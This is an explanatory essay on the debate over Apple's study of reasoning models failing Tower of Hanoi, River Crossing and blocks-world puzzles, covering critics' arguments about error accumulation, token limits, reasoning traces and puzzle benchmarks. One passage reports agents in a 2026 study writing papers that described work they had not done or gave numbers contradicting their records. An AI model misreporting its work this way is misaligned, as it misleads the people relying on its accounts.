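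One objection is that the models already knew this famous method, so the prompt told them nothing new. For the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no meaningful gain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a trial-and-error search, in which the solver tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the experiment doesn't separate finding a solution from carrying one out.

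### What the traces contained

The simulator could check the attempts inside Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces because the prompt told the model to list all the moves for each one. With one to three disks, the early attempts were usually right and the later ones were less accurate. With four to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly through the trace. With eight or more, almost no attempt was correct. When the model failed, it had often settled on a wrong answer early and used its remaining tokens without finding a better one.

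In one published trace, the model solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, and then goes through the same solution six more times. Shojaee and colleagues present this as wasted work, or "overthinking", but the model may have had some reason to check. According to the trace, the goal in the prompt listed only disk 1 on the third peg, and several of the repetitions deal with this apparent typo.

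The other trace, from River Crossing with only two pairs, is more damaging. The model first rejects a safe position because it leaves out an agent who is on that bank. Later it breaks the rule by sending the second actor and the second agent to the bank where the first actor is waiting alone, then marks the solution as correct. The plan has only five moves, so its length can hardly explain the model's failure to check a simple rule against the positions of four people.

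### The inference to "fundamental barriers"

The argument for a general limit rests on ruling out other explanations. The prompt contained every rule, so the models were not missing any facts. They failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, where the solution fits within the token limit, and usually made their first error in the first fifth of the solution. Critics still dispute whether such long answers test reasoning at all. Supplying the method didn't help, so finding it was not the only obstacle. The models also failed on an 11-move puzzle, so answer length cannot explain every failure.

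Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble carrying out and checking logical steps consistently, and have not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder problems. They add that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The results support the claim about consistency much better than the claim about fundamental barriers. The experiments found the puzzle sizes at which a handful of models failed in 2025. Showing that the barrier is fundamental would also require evidence that further training can't move it, and the study did not follow models across generations. Its comparison of reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts even suggests that training can move it, since the reasoning models collapsed at larger puzzle sizes.

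Shojaee and colleagues' explanation for River Crossing raises the same difficulty. They write that how models handle hard problems depends more on the solution patterns they learned in training than on the computational complexity of the problem. If that is right, a model trained on more River Crossing problems should be able to solve larger ones. Needing that training would still be a weakness, since a person who understands the rules doesn't need to have seen many examples with three pairs, but developers could reduce it.

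In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calls Apple's results "wrong" and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Even if he is right about the cause, the early models did fail in the way the study describes, but his explanation would count against the idea that the failure was built into the whole approach.

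### Marcus's "knockout" argument

In his widely read June 2025 post *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a conclusion about whether language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The study itself draws no conclusion on that question.

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the kind of program language models are based on, generalise well to problems that resemble their training data but tend to fail on problems that don't. Developers hoped that reasoning models would overcome this, but Marcus took the Apple results as evidence that they had not. He pointed out that Claude got fewer than 80 per cent of its attempts right with seven disks and almost none with eight, although programs have solved the Tower of Hanoi since 1957 and the code is free on the web. If models like these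 can't do what first-semester students do routinely, he wrote, their chances of reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

He acknowledged a weakness in the argument, that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study jointly with Shojaee, replied differently in a message that Marcus quotes. Mirzadeh said the argument was that the models' process, judging by their traces, "is not logical and intelligent", and never that humans have no limits.

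A few days later, Marcus added in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that some models succeeded with six disks, "giving the illusion of mastery", and collapsed by eight. Anyone who had tested them only on small problems would have concluded that they had learned the method. Nobody can tell in advance where a given model will fail, so users would have to test it on every kind and size of problem they care about.

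Marcus also cited other research that seemed to show the same pattern. The linguist Tal Linzen and colleagues had found that models did well on a language task with small grammars and short strings but quickly got worse as the task became more complex. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus added LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to resist contamination. Models scored zero in its hardest category.

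The practical warning applies to any model whose breaking point is unknown, even one that can manage many more than eight disks. The conclusion about AGI depends on a stronger premise, that models of this kind will keep failing at problems unlike those in their training data. In *Five quick updates*, Marcus approvingly quotes a software engineer who described language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The engineer's description no longer fits the best models, and failures at Tower of Hanoi in early 2025 proved a poor guide to what later models could do with new problems.

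### Kambhampati's view of reasoning traces

Marcus presented the Apple study as a victory for Subbarao Kambhampati too. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, helped create PlanBench and was among the first to report similar failures in OpenAI's o1. But his main argument is about what reasoning traces are, and it partly conflicts with how Shojaee and colleagues interpret their results.

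Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that models give better answers when they write a trace first, but deny that this makes the trace a reliable record of reasoning. Traces contain phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute", which people use when they notice something, but a model trained on human writing may produce them even if nothing comparable is happening inside it. Reinforcement learning also usually rewards only the final answer, so it does little to make the trace logically sound.

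The traces of large models are long, informal and hard to check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch on a task in which every step of the trace has an exact meaning. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, and always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

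f = g + h,

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each line of the trace records that A* has added a cell to the list or finished with one. A program can replay these lines and find the first invalid step, much as a simulator does with moves in Tower of Hanoi.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and path. Another was trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces swapped so that each maze had a different maze's trace. A third was trained without traces. On new mazes of the same type, the model without traces found a valid path 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for the model with correct traces and 83.3 per cent for the model with swapped traces. With a more open, cave-like type of maze, the difference between correct and swapped traces was much larger, at 56.2 per cent and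 89.1 per cent respectively.

The swapped traces could not have taught the model how to search the maze it was given, yet they helped at least as much as the correct ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share grew. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern helps the model more than correct content does.

The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct answers that had a fully valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

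These are very small models with a single narrow task, and one bad step is enough to make a trace invalid. On the ordinary mazes, 97.7 per cent of the correct answers came with a valid trace, so the connection between trace and answer can be close. Quanta Magazine describes work on larger models by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, who found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in the traces of leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Many other steps did have an effect, so the traces of large models are probably less dispensable than the maze experiments might suggest.

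Kambhampati's view is a problem for the Apple study, because Shojaee and colleagues treat the length of a trace as a measure of effort. In the maze experiments, length tracked difficulty only on familiar problems. On the type of maze the model had trained on, its traces were longer when A* needed a longer search (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). On the cave-like mazes, the correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a model that failed on grids with no walls, where the path is obvious, and often kept writing until it ran out of space. If the same is true of large models, the shorter traces near the collapse may show only that the puzzles had become unfamiliar, not that the models were making less effort.

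The simulator can check whether the moves in each attempt inside a trace are valid, whatever role the attempt played in producing the answer. But uncertainty about that role makes it doubtful whether these attempts show the model exploring, correcting itself or overthinking.

Kambhampati nevertheless told Quanta Magazine that the Apple study exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how far their training lets them follow steps. His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". On this view, the reasoning trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, because it makes a useful continuation more likely whether or not the words make sense.

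His conclusion is therefore milder than Marcus's. He told Marcus that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer" for using them, since an approximation is good enough for some purposes. He also accepts that newer models have extended the horizon, though unevenly. He thinks they probably did this with more examples and better reward signals, and that in most cases they still haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

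## The case against reading much into puzzle scores

Critics of the argument for a general limit mostly accept that the models failed, but they doubt that the failures matter much outside the puzzles, because moving disks and blocks has so little in common with the work people want from language models. The objection also applies to high scores, so solving Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks wouldn't show that a model can organise an office move.

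Two responses to Apple's June 2025 study contain much of the case. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, re-ran some of the Tower of Hanoi tests and compared the study with a long history of similar claims. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the puzzles mostly test something other than reasoning, although he doesn't believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence.

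### How puzzles differ from practical tasks

An office move is a little like blocks world, since the movers have to empty a room before they can fill it with another team's furniture. But unlike someone solving the puzzle, the organiser doesn't start with a complete set of rules, and may learn only on the day that the new building bans deliveries before nine. The inventory may leave out a heavy safe, or the lift may break down halfway through. The company also wants the move to be cheap, quick and quiet, and hasn't decided which matters most.

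| | Typical puzzle test | Typical practical task |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete, and all in the prompt | Partly unwritten |
| Information | The whole position is visible | Some facts are missing or wrong |
| Outcomes | Each legal move has one certain result | Actions can fail or depend on other people |
| Goal | One exact final position | Several aims, often vague or in conflict |
| Background knowledge | None needed | Often a great deal |
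| Help | No tools and no feedback | Software, colleagues, chances to fix mistakes |
| Marking | All or nothing | Partial success has some value |

A blocks world solver never has to find a missing fact, prepare for an action that fails, or decide whether a result is good enough. It can write the whole plan in advance because nothing unexpected will happen. A model could therefore be excellent at blocks world and poor at organising a relocation. The reverse is also possible, because an organiser can use a spreadsheet and correct mistakes, whereas one illegal move fails a puzzle answer.

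Some of these differences are easy to remove. Planning researchers have long studied problems with random outcomes or hidden facts, and a program can still score answers to them by simulating each answer many times. Vague goals are harder to include, because a program can check only precisely defined goals.

Some researchers now prefer to test models on real tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent (a language model that can use software over many steps) had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. At one point it forgot where some of its credentials were, a mistake that has no equivalent in blocks world, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. Realistic tests have limits too. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan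 points out that evaluating a model doesn't reveal whether the products built on it are useful.

Shojaee and colleagues concede much of this. In the limitations statement that contains the "narrow slice" remark, they also grant that the puzzles may not represent real-world problems or problems that need a lot of knowledge. Critics object that this statement comes directly after a conclusion about "generalizable reasoning". Results from a narrow slice support such a broad conclusion only if separate evidence shows that the slice is typical of the rest.

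### Following a known method

Goedecke objects that Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can follow an algorithm. Once a solver knows the method, it has no more decisions to make, however many disks there are. A mathematics problem requires the solver to choose an approach, notice when it isn't working and try another, which Goedecke thinks is closer to what people mean by reasoning.

He adds that developers trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, so the models may have better methods for those subjects than for puzzles. He compares the Apple study's reasoning to concluding that language models have made no real progress because their Petrarchan sonnets haven't improved. He sees the choice of puzzles as an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. A puzzle's difficulty is easy to increase, for example by adding a disk, but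 that doesn't make the puzzle a good test of reasoning.

Goedecke's main objection, however, is that the models are better at these puzzles than the study suggests, because they decline to attempt the longest solutions. When he gave DeepSeek-R1 ten disks, the model decided early in its trace that listing 1,023 moves by hand was impossible and began looking for a shortcut. No shortcut exists, because 1,023 moves is the minimum and the answer has to list every one. He concludes that past eight or nine disks, the puzzle tests whether a model can invent a way to avoid working through the method, rather than whether it can work through it. This would also explain why the traces became shorter.

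Goedecke had looked at the traces of only one model, and wrote that he would concede the point if others behaved differently. His explanation also doesn't account for some failures. With fewer disks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the task was tedious but carried on, and the models in the Apple study were already making mistakes at seven or eight disks. Readers also pointed out that the models failed at some of the other puzzles much earlier, with far fewer moves to write. Goedecke added this to his post as the best counter-argument.

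Chan responds that River Crossing requires searching through many possible moves, while Tower of Hanoi requires only following a fixed method. This may explain the difference in scores, but it weakens Goedecke's point about algorithms, because a puzzle that requires search tests more than the ability to follow a method.

Chan also reports that the models seemed to do much better on three pairs when he used the puzzle's familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their trace had failed to find it. Chan calls this his best argument for the Apple study, since it suggests that the models had memorised the solution.

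### Writing a program instead

A sensible worker asked to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks would write a short program and run it. Chan says he would do the same, because he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. By the study's logic, he says, he too lacks "generalizable reasoning". The models could write the program and explain the method, which he takes as evidence that they understood the puzzle.

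When a model writes a program that solves a well-known puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, it could be reciting the program from memory, so the program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. A program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be more convincing.

Shojaee and colleagues compare solving the puzzles to integrating by hand in an exam. The comparison works for small puzzles, but teachers don't set integrals that take a thousand steps, because the marks would then depend more on patience than on understanding.

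Goedecke expects that many people would fail the written test for the same reason. Only some have the patience to work through a thousand moves correctly, and nobody concludes that the rest can't reason. "Reasoning for ten steps is still reasoning," he writes, "even if you struggle to see the eleventh." Even a patient person who made one random slip in every 500 moves would complete the ten-disk solution without a mistake only about one time in eight. The written version is also harder than the toy, because a player with wooden disks can always see the current position.

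Neither Chan nor Goedecke tested anyone, so their claims about how people would do are guesses, though plausible ones. In the PlanBench experiment, 22 per cent of people failed on problems with only three to five blocks.

Marcus, who wants AGI to be as reliable as a machine, wrote that he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic. Chan replies that nobody has to use a language model by itself. If it can run code, it can do the arithmetic and solve the puzzle, and Chan argues that people should judge the whole system. This reply addresses long calculations better than Marcus's worry about reliability, because the model still has to use the tool when necessary and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the published River Crossing traces, Claude approved a five-move plan that broke the rules.

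### Sixty years of claimed limits

Chan sees the Apple study as the latest in a series of claims, going back to the 1960s, that neural networks have fundamental limits. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR). XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The perceptron multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by fixed weights w₁ and w₂, and gives 1 if

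w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where t is a threshold. Inputs of 0 and 0 must give 0, so t cannot be negative. A single 1 in either place must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so two 1s also give 1. XOR requires 0, which means that no choice of weights works.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and an output unit can combine the two results. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could help but doubted that anyone could train such networks. Many people drew the simpler conclusion that neural networks were a dead end, and the book helped trigger the first "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding fell.

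Chan's other examples are more recent. In the 1990s and 2000s, Marcus argued that fully connected networks with no specialised structure cannot learn important aspects of language. Until the mid-2010s, some learning theorists argued that neural networks can represent so many patterns that finding the right one is very hard in the worst case. Later critics called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Others collected simple problems that people could solve and models could not.

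According to Chan, critics who make these arguments tend to accept that neural networks do impressive things, then show that the networks fail in a simple or theoretical setting. They conclude that the impressive results must come from memorised examples or shallow rules of thumb.

Chan objects to the conclusion because it treats reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work by intuition rather than by writing formal proofs. He thinks anyone with limited time in a complicated world has to rely on rules of thumb. A learner might start by memorising examples, then learn shallow rules, and finally deeper ones that work more widely. It is therefore more useful to ask how well a model's rules carry over to the tasks people care about, which a single yes or no from a toy problem can't show.

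The history of claimed limits is a good reason for caution, but Chan listed the examples from memory and doesn't count how many of the limits held up. In at least two of his cases, the critics were right about the networks they described. A single-layer perceptron still cannot compute XOR, and Chan's reply to Marcus is that researchers moved on to networks with more structure. The failures of early reasoning models could likewise be real even if later models overcome them.

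### What machines can check, developers can train

Puzzle tests are also a flawed sample of what models can do, because developers can readily train models on the same puzzles. Testing a model on blocks world requires one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. A developer can use the same two programs for reinforcement learning, which needs a grade for every practice answer, and the checker can easily grade very large numbers of them. Shojaee and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a demonstration of how much this kind of training improves a model.

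Tasks that a machine can mark are not a fair sample of all tasks, because they include a large share of those on which models are likely to improve fastest. A set of machine-marked tests can therefore make progress look more general than it is.

Whether a puzzle score overstates or understates a model's ability depends on what developers chose to train. Chan suggests that early reasoning models learned from hard mathematics and programming problems, which don't reward carrying out hundreds of steps by hand. If so, the Tower of Hanoi scores understated the models' ability. If developers later add such puzzles to the training, the scores will rise even if nothing else improves, and outsiders can't easily tell what caused the increase.

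### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and models have improved rapidly on them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between these results and performance on open-ended work, where nobody can say in advance exactly what success would look like. Success in blocks world is very easy to verify, so if they are right, progress on it is a poor guide to progress on open-ended work.

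The critics' main evidence is a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

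The agents did all the engineering without help. They suggested hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed its approach fundamentally after that. These are mostly failures of judgement about what counts as good evidence and when to start again. A blocks world solver may have to abandon a bad plan, but it never has to judge whether a finished plan is good enough.

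*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, October 2026) also found that agents struggled with open-ended work. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the topics, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

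This evidence better supports the claim that a gap exists than the claim that it is growing, because showing growth would require results from at least two dates. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, acknowledges that its two lead writers are known for their position in this debate, which could have influenced the work. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

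It is also unclear whether verifiability separates the easy tasks from the hard ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Success was easy to measure as a gain in performance, but the best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human researchers' gain. OpenAI's figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, don't divide neatly by verifiability either. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. Yet they failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models, although code is usually easier to test than a research judgement.

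### What each side has to show

Defenders of puzzle tests can accept every row of the table above and still consider the tests useful. Physicists study falling objects in a vacuum, even though most objects fall through air, because air resistance would hide the effect they want to measure. Shojaee and colleagues likewise say that they varied problem size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within each puzzle, not to compare puzzles. A puzzle can also refute a general claim even if it resembles no other task. For example, one clear failure in blocks world would disprove the claim that a model can reliably apply any simple rules it is given.

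A model could fail a puzzle test and still do a practical job, because practical tasks often allow tools, feedback and second attempts, which puzzle tests usually don't. Defenders of the tests might argue that a model that loses track of blocks when it has complete information will do even worse when some is missing. This would follow if practical tasks were puzzles with extra difficulties, but the extra help can also make them easier.

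Inferring a general limit from a puzzle failure therefore requires more evidence. Chan asks for a strong empirical trend or a mathematical result that applies to actual models, rather than a few toy examples. He also wants critics of language models to explain why the limit doesn't show in tasks models already do well, such as writing code, and why it will survive researchers' efforts to remove it. He points out that larger models and researchers' work have removed many earlier failures, and that by 2025 models could often complete programming tasks that take a person an hour. He accepts that unreliability or sensitivity to wording may be fundamental, but expects the evidence to build up gradually. Anyone who treats a high puzzle score as proof of general planning ability needs similar evidence that the ability carries over to other tasks.

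Every experiment differs from real-world conditions, so critics of puzzle benchmarks need to do more than list the differences. They need to show that a particular difference caused the failure, for example by finding that models succeed when allowed to give shorter answers. Alternatively, they could find models that fail at blocks world but do well at practical work that also depends on the order of steps, such as reorganising a large program in which each change affects the next.

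## Whether failures on long solutions are failures of reasoning

One illegal move fails the whole answer, so a model could use the correct Tower of Hanoi method, get 99% of its moves right, and still almost never complete the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. Many critics of the Apple study think that such occasional errors, or limits on output length, caused the collapse in accuracy.

### How small errors add up

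Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, that a slip on one move makes a slip on the next neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting a whole N-disk solution right is then p multiplied by itself once for every move:

S(N) = p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
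| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively zero | 1.7% |

Although the chance of success is the same on every move, a graph of these scores against the number of disks would look like a collapse. An extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so S(N + 1) = p × S(N)². Squaring hardly changes a score close to 1, but it sharply lowers a middling one. In the last column, the score falls from 77 per cent at eight disks to 60 at nine, 36 at ten, 13 at eleven and 1.7 at twelve. On a graph against the number of moves, the same scores would decline smoothly, with no threshold.

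Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer, which in Tower of Hanoi means only three or four more disks.

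Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer employees, criticise the Apple study in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* for leaving out this baseline. A model that got 9,999 moves in 10,000 right would complete the 13-disk solution less than half the time. Without the baseline, they argue, readers can't tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly or as well as any slightly imperfect system would.

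### How much fits in one reply

A move written as [disk, from, to] takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. The Apple study's limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for at most twelve disks. Khan and colleagues assume 8 tokens a move, which still puts thirteen disks just over the limit, at 65,528. Models were certain to fail beyond twelve disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their November revision.

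The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks. That solution takes about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out 25 times within the limit. The models failed about five disks before the limit of thirteen that Khan and colleagues say matches the failure points in the Apple study. They also say that the reasoning trace uses up tokens, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 on a moderately hard puzzle, but the twelve-disk solution would fit even after 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

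### Lawsen's comment

The best-known version of the length argument appeared within days of the Apple study, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus. Lawsen first assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again after every move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, from about 20,000 at six disks to 81,000 at seven, and the models would reach their token limit almost exactly where their accuracy collapsed.

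Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen revised the comment. In the new version, Lawsen uses 10 tokens a move, accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues instead that the models chose to stop. The evidence is one person's attempt to repeat the test, posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Goedecke saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1's trace, and a choice to stop is a plausible explanation for those replies. But the Twitter example doesn't show how often the models in the Apple study did the same.

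Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, and listing them would take over 300,000 tokens. He reports that the models answered with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but he gives no scores and says he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper sample.

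The test measures whether a model can write a short recursive program, which it may well have memorized. The same function works for 3 disks or 30, so asking for 15 doesn't make the task harder. The result makes it hard to claim that the models hadn't learned the method, but it can't show that they would have applied it correctly for 255 moves, which is what they failed to do.

Lawsen later explained that he had meant the comment as a joke. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said it was full of errors and found its popularity "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces part of Lawsen's account, in which he says a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality, so what he intended as obvious satire looked like a real paper. Marcus used the admission against those who had cited the comment as a refutation.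 The admission is a good reason not to rely on the comment's authority, but anyone can check the token arithmetic, which holds for thirteen disks and above.

### Apple's replies on length and randomness

In an appendix to the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues answer the critics by looking at where the models first went wrong. With eight disks, the first error came at about move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures), and with ten at about move 100. The models made these errors well before they reached the end of the answer or the token limit.

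This is a good reply to the claim that the models ran out of space. It also counts against Lawsen's revised argument, because a list that is correct until it breaks off contains no wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies in the requested format, which probably excluded any without a list.

Early errors are consistent with the idea that long solutions fail because small slips add up. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each move wrong, about 63 per cent of its attempts will fail within the first 100 moves, however long the full solution is. For a ten-disk puzzle, which takes at least 1,023 moves, that means most attempts would fail in about the first tenth of the solution.

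Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the slips came from the randomness in how a model picks each token. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero. It did slightly worse on Tower of Hanoi, failing at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts with the usual randomness. In blocks world, it failed at four blocks, where it had solved 44.1 per cent.

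The experiment shows that removing randomness doesn't prevent the failures, but it is weaker evidence about their cause. These puzzles have essentially one problem at each size, and a model without randomness should give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated runs at one size amount to a single attempt. A model that succeeds 18 per cent of the time will usually fail a single attempt. Errors can also build up at temperature zero, because the most probable token can be wrong.

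### Whether a constant error rate fits

DeepSeek-R1's scores are consistent with a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2 per cent of puzzles with eight disks. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so the predicted success rate is the square of that, about 3 per cent, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. Its success rate did collapse at nine disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit a constant error rate less well. If its score at seven disks was just under 80 per cent, a constant rate would give about 64 per cent at eight, but it solved almost none.

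The position of the first error provides another test. The solutions for eight, ten and twelve disks begin with the same moves, so a model with a fixed chance of error on each move should make its first error at about the same point in all three. Instead, errors came sooner with eight disks than with ten, and with twelve disks they sometimes came before move 50.

Some of this could be chance. At an error rate of 1 per cent per move, about four attempts in ten fail before move 50, so a few early failures with twelve disks would be expected. But if the figures are averages over 25 attempts, a gap as large as the one between ten and twelve disks would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons.

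The results on small puzzles support the same conclusion. A first error at about move 100 suggests an error rate of about 1 per cent per move. At that rate Claude would score 73 per cent on five disks, but its score was almost perfect. Its error rate may have risen as the answer got longer, but that wouldn't explain why the first error came sooner with twelve disks than with ten, so the size of the puzzle seems to have mattered as well.

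Accumulated slips explain even less about River Crossing, where the models failed on an 11-move solution. To succeed only 4 per cent of the time over 11 moves, a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, which is far too many to call slips.

A sudden collapse on Tower of Hanoi therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning, because a small constant error rate also produces one. But a constant error rate is too simple to describe what Claude did.

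### Supplying the method

Giving a model the plan is one way to test whether it fails at planning or at execution. Shojaee and colleagues did this, and when the scores didn't improve, they took that as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. Others have run similar experiments and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could vary the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution. The prompt contained a rule for which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

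The models had to count moves, match each disk to its label and keep track of the pegs, but they didn't have to discover anything. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all fell as c grew, much as scores had in the Apple study.

Raju and Netrapalli explain the decline through attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others when it produces the next one. In a long list of similar tokens, a little of the weight goes to the wrong ones. These small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The errors are correlated, so they grow faster than independent slips would. Accuracy then depends on the length c and two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model is likely to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

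accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

This curve stays close to 1 for short answers and then drops more steeply than it would with a constant error rate. If a model scores 80 per cent at 127 moves, the formula gives 33 per cent at 255, against 64 per cent for a constant rate. The formula comes closer to Claude's scores, but it still doesn't predict a fall to almost zero.

Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, so a good fit is only modest support for a particular mechanism, and a version that assumes uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

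In a separate, more persuasive experiment, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply with each digit tagged by its place in the number, which makes the right digit easier to pick out. Flash then beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an ordinary prompt. The tags supplied no new facts about multiplication, so at least some of the earlier errors probably came from losing track of digits.

### Measuring execution alone

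Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and all the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), the task measures only how long the model can continue without a mistake.

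Most of the models tested without reasoning traces were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant here either.

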